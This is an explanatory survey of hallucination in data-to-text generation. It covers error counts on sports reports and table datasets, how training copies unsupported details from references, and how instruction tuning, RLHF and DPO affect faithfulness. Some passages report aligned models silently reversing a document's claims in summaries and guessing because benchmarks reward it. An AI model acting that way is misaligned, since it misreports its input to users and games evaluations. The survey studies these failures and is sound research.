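Game reports were the hardest task. Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) introduced the RotoWire dataset in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* and trained several networks on it from scratch. The dataset has an average of 628 records per basketball game. Crowdworkers read 20 sentences for each of 20 games and counted how many facts the statistics supported and how many they contradicted.

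| Writer | Supported facts per sentence | Contradicted facts per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 2.04 | 0.70 |
| Network with the most contradictions | 1.65 | 2.31 |
| Network with the fewest contradictions | 2.43 | 1.16 |
| Network with the most supported facts | 3.05 | 1.48 |

Many of the contradictions in the top row must be crowdworkers' mistakes, since sports journalists surely don't misreport seven facts in every ten sentences. The networks' figures presumably include such mistakes too. Even so, the worst network contradicted the statistics more often than it reported them correctly.

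Wiseman and colleagues also trained a program to extract facts from a report and look them up in the statistics. It found a match for 92% of the facts in the journalists' reports, 47–71% of those in the networks' reports and 99% of those from a simple template system. But the program didn't check claims about upcoming games, and every template report ended by saying that one team would next play the Dallas Mavericks and the other the Bulls, regardless of the actual schedule. The template scored lower than the networks on BLEU, with 7 against their 10–14.

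The network with the highest match rate generated a report on a game between the Utah Jazz and the Houston Rockets in Salt Lake City. In the report, both teams had the same record of 38 wins and 26 losses, the Rockets out-rebounded the Rockets 49 to 49, and the Rockets had a home crowd.

The 418 errors that Thomson and Reiter collected in 2020 came from 21 such reports, seven from each of three systems. The reports averaged 289 words, with about one error every 15 words. There were 184 wrong numbers, 105 wrong names and 80 other wrong words. Wiseman and colleagues' system averaged 20.3 errors per report, a 2019 system that planned its content before writing averaged 20.9, and a 2020 system averaged 15.0. The systems wrote about different games, so these averages are only a rough comparison. Thomson and Reiter think publishable sports stories need to average fewer than one error each, and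 preferably no more than one error per ten stories. *Generation Challenges* (2021) describes a larger collection, in which three annotators marked errors in 30 reports from each of the same systems.

The systems often wrote false half-time scores, which they could have worked out by adding the quarter scores in the input. They nearly always misused "double-double", the term for a player who reaches ten or more in exactly two of five statistics. Other errors concerned earlier games that the input didn't cover. Thomson and Reiter tried an extended version of the 2017 extraction program on their reports, and it caught only 34% of the wrong numbers and 39% of the wrong names. The match rates of 47–71% were therefore probably too high.

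### Single sentences and small graphs

Short texts leave less room for error, and each output in the ToTTo task is a single sentence about a few highlighted table cells. Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *ToTTo*, asked people to rate 500 sentences from each of two encoder-decoder models built from BERT. A sentence counted as faithful only if the table or one of the reference texts supported everything in it. The models' sentences were faithful 76% and 74% of the time, compared with 94% for reference texts judged the same way. One output reported that the 1956 motorcycle Grand Prix season had eight races, but it had six, and getting the number right would have required counting rows.

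Harkous and colleagues had crowdworkers compare texts from their fine-tuned GPT-2 with human-written reference texts, using 150 examples from each of four datasets. A text counted as accurate if it conveyed all the information in the reference, with nothing added or repeated.

| Dataset | Best earlier system | Fine-tuned GPT-2 | The same, with type signals (subject, relation and so on) |
|---|---|---|---|
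| WebNLG | 44% | 72% | 80% |
| LDC2017T10 (graphs of sentence meanings) | 59% | 69% | 77% |
| Cleaned E2E (restaurants) | 86% | 89% | 91% |
| ViGGO (remarks about video games) | 81% | 81% | 83% |

GPT-2 did much better than the earlier system on WebNLG without any instruction alignment, which is consistent with the gains Kale and Rastogi got from pre-training T5.

These ratings combine all kinds of error. Anders (2021) separates them for T5 in *Controlling Hallucination while Generating Text from Structured Data*, a Cambridge master's dissertation. Anders collected 114 human judgements of texts that T5 wrote from WebNLG graphs. About three-quarters of the texts were fluent, and Anders assessed only those for faithfulness. Half of them passed a strict standard that also failed texts for missing facts. Of the 42 that failed, four contained a hallucination, and most of the others left something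 out, especially when the graph had five or more triples.

Axelsson and Skantze (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*, summarise a 2022 comparison by Yin and Wan with similar results. T5 and BART, another pre-trained encoder-decoder, added almost no information that was not in the graphs they wrote from, but they did get facts wrong, and more pre-training made this worse.

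Anders suggests that some language models are wordier than others and that T5 is one of the terser ones. The evidence doesn't show whether GPT-2 is one of the wordier ones, as its training on continuing text might suggest, because Anders tested only T5 and Harkous and colleagues' ratings don't separate additions from omissions. The dataset may also matter as much as the model. Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation*, note that earlier networks trained on E2E also erred mainly by omission.

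### GPT-3 and ChatGPT prompted with graphs

Yuan and Färber (2023), in *Evaluating Generative Models for Graph-to-Text Generation*, gave linearised graphs to two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 (which they call GPT-3) and an early ChatGPT, with the prompt "Generate text from graph:" and no examples. On WebNLG's 1,862 test graphs, text-davinci-003 scored 20 BLEU and ChatGPT 11, while a fine-tuned T5 had scored 60. Both OpenAI models had already undergone instruction alignment, so the results don't show what the base GPT-3 could do.

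One of these graphs contained two facts: Abner W. Sibal fought in World War II, and Joseph Stalin was a commander in it. GPT-3 called Sibal "one of the battles fought during the war". ChatGPT recognised him as a person but wrote more than 200 words praising his courage and leadership, and added that Stalin had acknowledged his role. Long inventions like this help to explain why ChatGPT scored below GPT-3. On a dataset of scientific abstracts, both models wrote that a correlation analysis evaluated the accuracy, when the accuracy evaluated the analysis. Yuan and Färber give examples of errors but no counts.

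Axelsson and Skantze told ChatGPT to be brief and to express only what it was given. ChatGPT scored 42 BLEU on the 2020 WebNLG test set, and they saw none of the long continuations. The two test sets differ, but the prompt was probably a large part of the reason for these results.

Axelsson and Skantze then counted errors on new data. They took 70 seven-triple graphs about people from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, and made two altered copies of each. In one, they swapped the names and values for other real ones, which made it false. In the other, they used invented names and values. Crowdworkers' labels agreed hardly better than chance (kappa 0.016), so the researchers labelled the triples themselves.

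| Data | Triples stated correctly (of 490) | Omitted | Contradicted | Texts with an addition (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 471 | 2 | 17 | 12 |
| False | 470 | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| Invented | 468 | 13 | 9 | 9 |

ChatGPT's texts conveyed 96% of the triples correctly, but 31 of the 210 texts (15%) contained an added fact. A recurring one was that the person "was survived by" a spouse, child or parent. At least with this prompt, the instruction-aligned ChatGPT added facts much more often than most of the strong fine-tuned systems in Yin and Wan's comparison, which had not been through instruction alignment.

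### Reference texts that go beyond the data

Systems learned to make some of these errors from their reference texts. Dhingra and colleagues report that 62% of the reference texts in WikiBio contain information missing from the accompanying table. Rebuffel and colleagues' annotators judged only 32% of a sample of 300 reference texts fully factual. For example, the table for the cyclist Kian Emadi lists his discipline, role and team, but not the date of birth and British nationality given in his reference text.

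ToTTo's sentences also come from Wikipedia, but Parikh and colleagues had annotators revise them. The annotators first highlighted the table cells that supported each sentence. They found no support for 30% of the sentences, and those examples were dropped. They then deleted every phrase that the cells didn't support and replaced pronouns with names where necessary. Other annotators corrected the grammar. One original sentence called the sprinter Gabriele Becker only "she" and began with a German under-23 title that the table doesn't mention. The final version reads "Gabriele Becker competed at the 1995 World Championships both individually and in the relay." Annotators deleted unsupported wording from 85% of the sentences, and the average length fell by around 40%, from 26.6 to 15.9 tokens.

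Datasets in which a program builds the graphs have similar problems, but they have been checked less thoroughly. EventNarrative matches graphs of events with passages from Wikipedia. According to Axelsson and Skantze, its makers examined 500 examples and found about 96% of the graphs' entities and relations in the text. This check measures how much of the graph the text omits, but not how much the text adds. In AGENDA, the collection of scientific abstracts that Yuan and Färber used, a program extracted a graph from each abstract. In the example they print, the abstract reports an accuracy of over 80% for one Japanese particle and under 40% for another. Neither figure is in the graph, so a model could match the abstract only by making up numbers.

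WebNLG has a better reputation because crowdworkers wrote its texts from the triples. But human judges in Anders's study found only half the reference texts both fluent and faithful, even in a version of the dataset that was meant to be consistent. Harkous and colleagues' classifier accepted 95% of the reference texts in the version they used. Anders counted small slips, such as a few missing letters, as errors, which probably explains much of the gap.

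### Why a model repeats the additions

Suppose that 60% of the reference texts about footballers mention a nationality, although none of the tables has one. Let $q$ be the probability that the model mentions a nationality. Training minimises the average negative log-probability of the reference texts (the cross-entropy), and for this one choice it is

$$L(q) = -0.6 \ln q - 0.4 \ln(1-q)$$

The derivative of the loss is $-0.6/q + 0.4/(1-q)$, which is zero at $q = 0.6$, where the loss is 0.67. A model that almost always kept to the table, with $q = 0.01$, would have a loss of 2.77. Training therefore pushes the model to depart from the table as often as the people who wrote the references did.

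The same holds for whole texts. If $p(y \mid x)$ is the share of references for input $x$ that read $y$, and $q(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability for $y$, then

$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x) \ln q(y \mid x) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ depends only on the data. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals $p$, so a model reaches the lowest possible loss only by reproducing the frequencies in its data exactly. If references often leave a fact out, the model learns to omit it too.

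The output then depends on the decoding rule. Sampling adds a nationality to 60% of texts. Greedy decoding adds one every time if a single nationality token has a probability of 0.6 and the only alternative has 0.4. But the 60% may be spread over several words. After "Marek Dolan is a", a model might give 0.25 to "Scottish", 0.20 to "Polish", 0.15 to "Czech" and 0.40 to "footballer". Greedy decoding then writes "footballer" and never mentions a nationality. It therefore makes common, predictable additions every time and suppresses varied ones.

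Rebuffel and colleagues used a program to label each word of a text as supported or unsupported by the table. In WikiBio's references, 23.8% of the words were unsupported, compared with 4.2% in the texts of a standard network trained on those references. Many of the additions in WikiBio are details such as birth dates, which no model could predict from the table, so decoding that favours probable words should omit many of them.

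However, the 4.2% figure is probably too low, because the program caught only 60% of the words that people had marked as hallucinated. It also gives a word partial credit if the word often appears alongside similar table entries elsewhere in the dataset, which favours the stereotyped guesses a model is likely to make. Even a small share of unsupported words can leave many texts with errors. Another network had 10.1% unsupported words, and human raters found only 55% of its texts fully factual.

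### What cleaning the data achieved, and what it cost

If bad references cause hallucination, removing the bad parts should reduce it. Rebuffel and colleagues tried this in two ways on WikiBio. The simpler way was to delete every unsupported word from the references and train the standard network on what remained.

The other version kept the full sentences but gave the network three decoders that worked side by side, one for content, one for hallucination and one for fluency. During training, the content decoder was active on supported words, the hallucination decoder on unsupported ones, and the fluency decoder on all words. When the network wrote new texts, the weights were 0.4 for content, 0.1 for hallucination and 0.5 for fluency. The network could therefore learn from a whole sentence without learning to imitate all of it.

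| System | Unsupported words | PARENT recall | BLEU | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 4.2% | 45.0% | 41.8 | 13.8 |
| Trained on filtered references | 0.7% | 42.5% | 34.7 | 12.0 |
| Three weighted decoders | 1.4% | 46.4% | 41.6 | 14.6 |

Filtering the references removed more than four-fifths of the unsupported words from the network's output, which is good evidence that the references caused them. The same program filtered the references and scored the outputs, so the measured drop is somewhat overstated. The texts also became shorter and covered less. Given a table that described Wayne R. Dynes as a professor, historian and encyclopedist, the network trained on filtered references wrote only that he "is a professor".

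Human raters saw the same trade-off. They judged 86% of the filtered network's texts fully factual, compared with 77% for the three decoders, but its texts covered an average of 4.07 table entries instead of 4.46. They did not rate the standard network, so there is no human measurement of the improvement over it. Changing the decoders' weights also shifts the balance between precision and recall. On the validation data, setting the hallucination decoder's weight to zero raised PARENT precision from 79.0% to 80.4% and lowered recall from 46.4% to 45.0%.

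Dropping whole examples also has drawbacks. Rebuffel and colleagues cite an experiment by Filippova, who trained a network on only the cleanest 20% of the data. Its texts were more precise than those of a network trained on all the data, but PARENT recall and BLEU were low. *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (2020) addresses how to keep basketball reports faithful to the data. Thomson and Reiter comment that its method brings text and data closer together but limits the kinds of sentence the system can write.

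Filtering did more damage on noisier data. Rebuffel and colleagues trained networks on ToTTo's original Wikipedia sentences, before the annotators' revisions. Raters found 21% of the standard network's outputs fully factual, 50% of the filtered network's and 56% of the three decoders'. But only 9% of the filtered network's outputs were fully fluent, because it had learned from sentences with holes in them and often left out the subject. The standard network managed 26% and the three decoders 50%. (The percentages fit a sample of just 34 texts, so the smaller differences mean little.)

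Anders found that clean data could make up for a much smaller dataset when the model was pre-trained. T5 scored 31.1 on PARENT after training on 20,000 consistent WebNLG examples and 20.8 after training on 100,000 noisier ones. When Anders mixed in examples from other datasets, whether those were clean made no clear difference. Each example carried a prefix naming its dataset, and a model that learns frequencies for each kind of input can learn different frequencies for each prefix.

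### Errors that bad data does not explain

The likelihood argument explains errors that are common in the references, but not why a model would make more errors than its references do. On WikiBio, the standard network added less unsupported information than the people who wrote the training texts, but on RotoWire, the networks contradicted the statistics between 1.7 and 3.3 times as often as the journalists did. Nearly half of the errors Thomson and Reiter found were wrong numbers, and journalists seldom print a wrong score. The networks had to find the right value among hundreds of records, and sometimes add two of them together, after training on fewer than 5,000 games.

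Clean datasets give a more direct test. ViGGO was designed so that its reference texts would match the data perfectly, and Cleaned E2E is a heavily corrected version of E2E. Crowdworkers still judged 19% of GPT-2's texts on ViGGO and 11% on Cleaned E2E inaccurate. Harkous and colleagues' classifier put the rates at 8% and 1%, and it also marked 3% of ViGGO's human-written texts as inaccurate. GPT-2 may therefore have made very few errors on Cleaned E2E, but it still made a meaningful number on ViGGO.

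The type signals raised GPT-2's accuracy on WebNLG from 72% to 80% with the same training texts, so some of the errors came from how the model processed its input.

Parikh and colleagues take ToTTo as strong evidence that models struggle with faithfulness even when the references are faithful. The gap between 76% for the better model and 94% for the references supports them, but *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems* (2024) reports that the dataset's inputs are often faulty. For example, annotators did not always highlight the cells a sentence depends on, so a model sometimes has to guess at information missing from its input.

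Pre-training text may be another source of additions. Parikh and colleagues tested two models, one pre-trained on books alone and the other on books and Wikipedia, which includes the unrevised versions of ToTTo's test sentences. On tables unlike those in the training set, 74% of the books-only model's sentences were faithful, compared with 67% of the other's. On familiar kinds of table, the model trained with Wikipedia did slightly better, by 81% to 79%.

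ChatGPT wrote "was survived by" without any fine-tuning on a data-to-text dataset by Axelsson and Skantze. The phrase is common in obituaries, and a model that has learned the frequencies of ordinary biographical prose would tend to produce it. The likelihood argument applies to pre-training text, including any toxic text in it, as well as to reference texts. But OpenAI has not disclosed ChatGPT's training data, so outsiders cannot compare the frequencies.

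## Instruction alignment and its measured effect on hallucination

Instruction alignment doesn't eliminate hallucination. The ChatGPT version that added "was survived by" to its biographies and the GPT-3 version that described a soldier as a battle had both been instruction-aligned. Whether alignment reduces hallucination depends on which answers the training rewards, as the mathematics of the training shows.

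### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning comes first, and it uses the same loss as any other fine-tuning. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built the InstructGPT models from GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, which came from the contractors and from OpenAI's customers. Because the loss is the same, the likelihood argument still applies, and a model trained on embellished answers will learn to embellish.

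Other collections reuse existing datasets, including some data-to-text ones, by putting an instruction in front of each input. Google's FLAN collection (2021) includes WebNLG, E2E and DART. The training data for T0 (2021), a model from the BigScience research project, includes WikiBio. The collection behind Flan-T5 (2022) draws on both the FLAN and T0 collections. When Flan-T5 is given only an instruction and a WebNLG graph to describe, it is doing a task it was trained on, so its score doesn't show how instruction tuning affects performance on a new task. T0 was also trained on WikiBio's reference texts, which contain details that the input data don't support.

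Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the largest GPT-3, one on about a million examples from FLAN and the other on about a million from T0. Their contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the FLAN version 78% of the time and to those of the T0 version 79% of the time. The researchers think this is partly because public datasets lean towards classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' requests. The contractors judged the overall quality of answers to customers' prompts, so the result is weak evidence of how faithful each model would be to a table.

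### A reward fitted to preferences

Preference training needs a measure of how good an answer is. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. They then trained a reward model, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and produces a number $r(x, y)$. For $K$ ranked answers, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

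where $y_w$ is the answer that the rater preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The loss treats $\sigma$ of the reward gap as the probability that a rater prefers $y_w$. A gap of 0 means that raters are evenly split, a gap of 1 means that 73% prefer the first answer, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

The loss does not measure whether an answer matches the input, so a faithful answer earns a higher reward than an unfaithful one only if raters notice the difference and care about it. A rater who compares two descriptions of Marek Dolan without looking back at the triples may well prefer the one that begins "Young Marek Dolan", because it reads more like a newspaper. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. They put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but the researchers reversed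 that priority for the final evaluation.

### Reward minus a penalty for drift

In the next stage, the model writes answers and reinforcement learning makes the highly rewarded ones more probable. If this ran unchecked, the model could drift into odd text that happens to score well with an imperfect reward model. The training therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, which is the instruction-tuned one. The quantity to maximise is

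$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the new model's probability for the answer and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. (InstructGPT's objective had a further term for predicting ordinary pre-training text, which limited the losses on standard tests.)

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

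To see why, rearrange the solution to get $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$ and put this into the objective. The terms in $\pi_0$ cancel and leave

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Suppose the instruction-tuned model assigns a probability of 0.4 to a faithful description of Dolan and 0.6 to an embellished one. Let $\beta$ be 0.5 and the reward gap be 1. The preferred answer's probability is then multiplied by $e^{1/0.5} = 7.39$ before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

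| Raters prefer | Weight of faithful answer | Weight of embellished answer | New probability of faithful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The faithful answer | 0.4 × 7.39 = 2.96 | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| Neither | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| The embellished answer | 0.4 | 0.6 × 7.39 = 4.43 | 0.08 |

If raters split 73–27, the probability of the faithful answer moves to 0.83 when the majority prefers it and to 0.08 when the majority prefers the unfaithful one. With a weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.25$, the same split moves it to 0.97 or 0.01. Real training only approximates this optimum, but it shifts the probability in the same direction. Preference training therefore amplifies whatever raters like, including unsupported details if they like those.

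The formula also shows a limit of preference training, which reweights answers that the model can already produce. If a faithful report on a whole basketball game starts at a probability of 0.001, the same reward gap raises it only to about 0.007.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, reaches the same target without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It starts from the rearranged solution, in which the reward equals $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_0)$ plus a term in $Z(x)$. Two answers to the same prompt share the same $Z(x)$, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

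$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The Dolan example confirms that the two routes agree. When raters prefer the faithful answer, its probability rises from 0.4 to 0.83, a factor of 2.08, and the embellished answer's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.17, a factor of 0.28. The logarithms of these factors differ by 2, and multiplying by $\beta = 0.5$ recovers the reward gap of 1. DPO therefore depends just as much on which answers raters favour in the preference pairs.

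### InstructGPT's fall from 41% to 21%

The best-known evidence that alignment reduces hallucination comes from Ouyang and colleagues. Their contractors checked outputs on closed-domain tasks, where the answer should contain only information from the input. GPT-3 made up information in 41% of cases and InstructGPT in 21%.

The paper's examples of these tasks are summarisation and answering questions from a supplied text. Among the customer prompts used for the contractors' rankings, 4.2% were for summarisation, 2.6% for question answering of this kind and 1.9% for extraction, and there was no category for writing from data. The result is still relevant here because keeping to a passage is similar enough to keeping to a table.

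Scale can't explain the fall in hallucination, since the researchers pooled the same three model sizes, from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters, for both figures. But they compared the base model with models that had been through both instruction tuning and preference training, so the figures don't show which stage reduced hallucination. The prompts probably also favoured InstructGPT, since Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that prompts written for an instruction-following model put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. A base model that continues a prompt instead of carrying it out will write a lot that isn't in the input, so some of the 41% may be failures to understand the task. The researchers found a smaller improvement in toxicity.

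InstructGPT's hallucination rate of 21% would be poor for a model in 2026, but its before-and-after comparison is still useful because few other comparisons hold the model constant.

### Reliance on the input rises, then falls

Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tracked models throughout instruction tuning, not just at the start and end. They asked questions accompanied by text that contradicted what the model had learned in pre-training, such as a passage naming Lyon as the capital of France, and counted how often the model gave the passage's answer. Their tests included altered biographies of 500 real people, 400 questions on invented world events, and instructions to end a famous quotation with the wrong word.

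When Llama 2 7B was trained on an instruction collection called TULU, its reliance on the passage rose from 30% to 60% early in training, then fell to around 35%. On the invented world events, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. Reliance also rose and then fell with two other models (Pythia and Mistral) and two other collections (Alpaca and UltraChat). Scores on standard benchmarks, including the reading comprehension test SQuAD, kept improving as reliance fell, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed the decline. Reliance still fell when the model was told to prioritize the passage.

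The final 35% is still slightly above the initial 30%. In this case, instruction tuning first made the model more faithful than its base version, then reversed most of that improvement.

Goyal and colleagues looked for the cause by changing the training data for Llama 2:

| Training data | Does reliance on the passage fall after its early rise? |
|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | Yes |
| Alpaca without examples that name countries or their capitals (5% of the data), tested on capitals | Yes |
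| Only the Alpaca examples that come with a supplied text (about 30%) | Yes |
| Alpaca without the 25% of examples whose answers are easiest to predict when the supplied text is hidden | Barely |

The second row rules out the idea that the model simply memorised facts that conflict with the test. The third row is more surprising, because every example in it comes with a text to use, but the model often doesn't need that text. One of the paper's examples supplies an overview of Lionel Messi's career and asks which country he plays for, which the model can answer from its training. Another asks for a ranking of players from a table of scores, which the model can't produce without the table.

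Early in training, the model does badly on questions like the one about the ranking, so they dominate the gradient and increase attention to the supplied text. Once the model answers most of them correctly, questions like the one about Messi account for more of the remaining loss. The model can reduce that loss by attending to the name "Messi" and recalling the answer, which reduces attention to the text. Goyal and colleagues prove that this happens in a one-layer transformer under simplifying assumptions. Attention to the supplied text also rose and then fell in Llama 2, though they don't treat that as proof that the same mechanism operates in a large network.

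In data-to-text generation, the size of the problem therefore depends on whether the model already remembers facts about the subject. Given a table about Messi, a model may write what it remembers about him instead of what is in the table. It has no such memories of Marek Dolan, and this experiment gives no reason to expect it to ignore the triples about him.

Training on passages with deliberately false facts helped only partly. When these examples equaled 10% of the Alpaca data in size, the model relied more on the altered biographies, but it did no better on the altered quotations, and its SQuAD accuracy fell from 76% to 62%.

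Two other studies trace the problem to the mix of training examples. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, found that instruction-tuned models became worse at using information in the user's input when they ran with the chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. The paper's 2024 version reports that few examples in three instruction datasets depended on supplied text, and that marking those examples during training improved performance on tasks that need such text. Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, found that models tuned on examples with supplied text kept closer to the text they were given and drew less on memory than models tuned on examples without it.

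### Following instructions and keeping to the passage

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dancing in Chains*, measured a larger loss of faithfulness. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, first on question answering and summarisation from supplied passages, then on about 257,000 general instructions with answers. A separate model scored faithfulness by checking whether the passage entailed each generated sentence, much as Dušek and Kasner did for triples.

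| Measure (0 to 1) | Before general instruction tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following, rated by GPT-4 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Faithfulness when writing full sentences or summaries | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Overlap with reference texts on the same tasks | 0.34 | 0.32 |

Faithfulness fell by a third while the overlap score barely changed, which is another reason not to rely on BLEU and similar metrics. Faithfulness fell much less when the model only had to copy a short answer from the passage.

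Answer length accounts for part of the loss in faithfulness, but not all of it. Answers in the instruction data averaged 305 tokens, compared with 140 or fewer in the passage-based datasets, and a longer text has more room for additions. Wu and colleagues therefore looked separately at outputs no longer than the reference answer and at outputs more than 100 tokens longer than it. Faithfulness fell substantially in both groups, and more in the long one.

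The reverse experiment started with Vicuna-7B, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B. Fine-tuning it on the passage-based tasks made it more faithful but lowered its instruction-following score by 37.9%.

However, the first experiment doesn't show that alignment makes a base model less faithful, because it began with a model that had just been trained to keep to supplied passages. The researchers had also removed examples with supplied text from the instruction data to keep the two kinds of training separate. A model would be expected to forget some of its earlier training after a long period in which nothing required a passage. Still, the prompts said not to add new information, so a model that had learned to follow instructions should have complied. The finding applies most directly to a developer who fine-tunes a model for data-to-text generation and then trains it further as a general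 assistant. Mixing both kinds of data gave a better balance than training on either alone, though Wu and colleagues judged that even this fell far short of the best of both.

### Base and aligned versions compared in 2026

The most detailed recent comparison follows the same models through each stage. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of short documents. The documents in each pair differ only in their central claim, which the model should accept as true in one and reject in the other. The researchers asked models to summarise each document and counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim as written, even if it added a clearly separate disclaimer. They then calculated the faithfulness rate on documents that agree with the model's beliefs minus the rate on documents that conflict with them.

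| Model | Gap after instruction tuning (percentage points) | Gap after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 |
| The researchers' own training of Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7 | 21.8 |

A final stage of reinforcement learning on automatically checkable answers didn't close the gap in any of these model families. Models summarised the agreeable documents almost perfectly, so they could do the task.

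The type of error also changed. On health, science and social topics where safety training is active, the instruction-tuned Tulu 3 70B was faithful 91% of the time and reported the opposite of the document's claim, without saying so, 6% of the time. After DPO, faithfulness fell to 36% and these reversals rose to 47%. Zahraei and colleagues distinguish reversals from hallucination, which they define as inventing content that is not in the source. They are still contradictions in the sense used for data-to-text generation, and a reader has no way of spotting them.

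They suggest that preference pairs for harmlessness often mark faithful summaries of false or offensive claims as the worse answer. That would be the bottom row of the Dolan table, with raters preferring the unfaithful text. Two of their experiments support the idea. Removing safety data from their own training run improved faithfulness on the safety topics by 2.2 points after instruction tuning and 7.5 points after DPO. Rebuilding the DPO pairs so that faithful summaries were the preferred ones cut the overall gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points. The algorithm stayed the same and only the preferences changed. (*SCOPE* (2025) reports that training aimed at faithfulness also helps an instruction-tuned model on ToTTo.)

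But safety data explains only part of the gap. Removing it reduced the overall gap after DPO from 21.8 points to 20.2, and made faithfulness slightly worse on factual and mathematical claims. Errors on those claims look more like the ones Goyal and colleagues studied, in which a model falls back on what it learned in training. The gap was also larger for the bigger Llama 3.1 model, at 26.1 points for 70 billion parameters compared with 7.2 for 8 billion, presumably because what a larger model learned in training is harder for the document to override.

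The researchers evaluated the base model with a different measure, using OLMo 3 7B. They took summaries written by the final aligned model and computed how often each earlier version scored a faithful summary above an unfaithful one. Between the base model and the final model, alignment lowered this rate on safety topics and raised it on factual, mathematical and subjective claims.

Most data-to-text inputs belong with the second group, where the models had no firm belief and the gap was close to zero. A restaurant record or a set of goal counts contains little that could conflict with a firm belief. Tables about vaccine injuries or crime by ethnic group might be different, but the experiment tested only prose documents that presented each claim as the finding of a large study. In data-to-text tests, Kochelka and colleagues found that false input had only a small and uncertain effect.

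*It's Not What You Say* needs a more cautious reading, because it concerns beliefs rather than documents.

*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models on yes–no questions, after a context that expresses a belief the model's own knowledge contradicts. In most cases, the base version agreed with the stated belief at least as often as the tuned version. Qwen3-8B was an exception, since its tuned version agreed 18.1% more. Resisting a false belief is an improvement when the user wants the truth, but it is an error when the user wants the model to report the input's contents. The result fits the other evidence that tuning can make models rely less on the input, but the study didn't test how well they describe data.

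### Grading that rewards guesses

The benchmarks developers use to compare models could encourage hallucination even if preferences favoured faithful answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that hallucination survives alignment because most benchmarks reward guessing. They make the same argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), published in *Nature*.

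Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, and abstaining scores zero, so guessing has the higher expected score for any $p$ above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined used this scoring. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, on which "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains some hallucination.

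They propose that each question state a confidence target $t$ and that a wrong answer cost $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering then has an expected score of

$$p - (1 - p)\,\frac{t}{1 - t}$$

which is above zero only when $p > t$. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

The argument is sound as far as incentives go, but the 2025 paper supports it with a survey of benchmarks and does not test how much changing the grading would reduce hallucination. Demonstrations may also encourage guessing. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) report that instruction tuning can make models more informative but less truthful when the answers contain facts that pre-training covered poorly.

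Much of this concerns facts that a model has to recall, such as a stranger's birthday, but in data-to-text generation the facts are in the input. A model that writes "15 goals" when the number in the triple is 12 had no need to guess, and giving credit for "I don't know" would do little to prevent the mistake. Kalai and colleagues attribute some errors of this sort to a poor model rather than missing knowledge. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and found one. Miscounting the races in a table of Grand Prix results is a similar failure, which better reasoning is more likely to fix than better grading is.

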